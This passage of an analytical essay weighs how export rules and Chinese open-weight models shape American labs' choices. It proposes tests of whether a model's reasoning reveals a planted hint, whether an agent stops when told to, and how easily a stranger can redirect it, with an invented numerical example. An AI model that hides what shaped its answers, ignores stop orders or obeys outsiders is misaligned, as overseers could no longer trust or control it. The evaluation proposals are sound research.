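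Regulation may add to the imbalance. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models for cybersecurity risks but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, companies that keep control of their models face more scrutiny than companies that release them openly.

The effect on what American companies build is easier to see. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In July the White House called for more American open models, and in August OpenAI published the weights of two models, its first open language models since 2019. Meta had been releasing open models for years, but the timing and Altman's remark make it likely that Chinese success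 influenced OpenAI. If so, a foreign competitor changed an American company's choice within months by showing that an alternative worked. The change was away from control, though, because a company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

Open models may also be pushing American companies toward work that is harder to copy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, predicts in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that open models will take over more of the market for repetitive automation. He thinks closed companies could stay ahead in other areas, potentially by using reinforcement learning on live feedback from their users. If he is right, cheap Chinese open models would take over simple, predictable jobs and give American companies more reason to build systems that keep changing after release, even if nobody in Beijing planned it. Such systems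 would be harder to test, because the version engineers tested would not be the one in use a month later.

### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would measure how each laboratory divides its compute and engineers among different kinds of AI before and after a restriction. It would record totals as well as shares, to distinguish laboratories that changed direction from those that only slowed down. Laboratories keep these figures secret, but researchers could learn something from their models.

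The November 2026 rule is a good test case because it will hurt some Chinese laboratories much more than others. Researchers could compare laboratories that rent chips abroad with those that mainly use chips in China, by testing each group's open-weight models from before and after the February 2027 licensing deadline. They could check whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, whether an agent stops when told to, and how easily a stranger can redirect it.

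As an invented example, suppose that the written steps of models from laboratories renting abroad reveal a planted hint in 60% of tests before the deadline and 50% a year later, while the rate at other laboratories falls from 60% to 55%. Something that affected both groups, such as a new training method, probably caused half of the first group's 10-point drop. The best estimate would then be that the rule made the first group's reasoning 5 points less honest.

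American companies are also getting better at blocking distillation. A laboratory that loses its rented chips and its access to American models in the same month might change its methods because of either loss, so researchers would need to know how much each laboratory had relied on distillation. They would also need the laboratories to keep publishing their weights. If Moonshot stopped publishing because it had fewer chips and wanted to earn more from each model, researchers would lose track of one of the companies that the rule had affected most.
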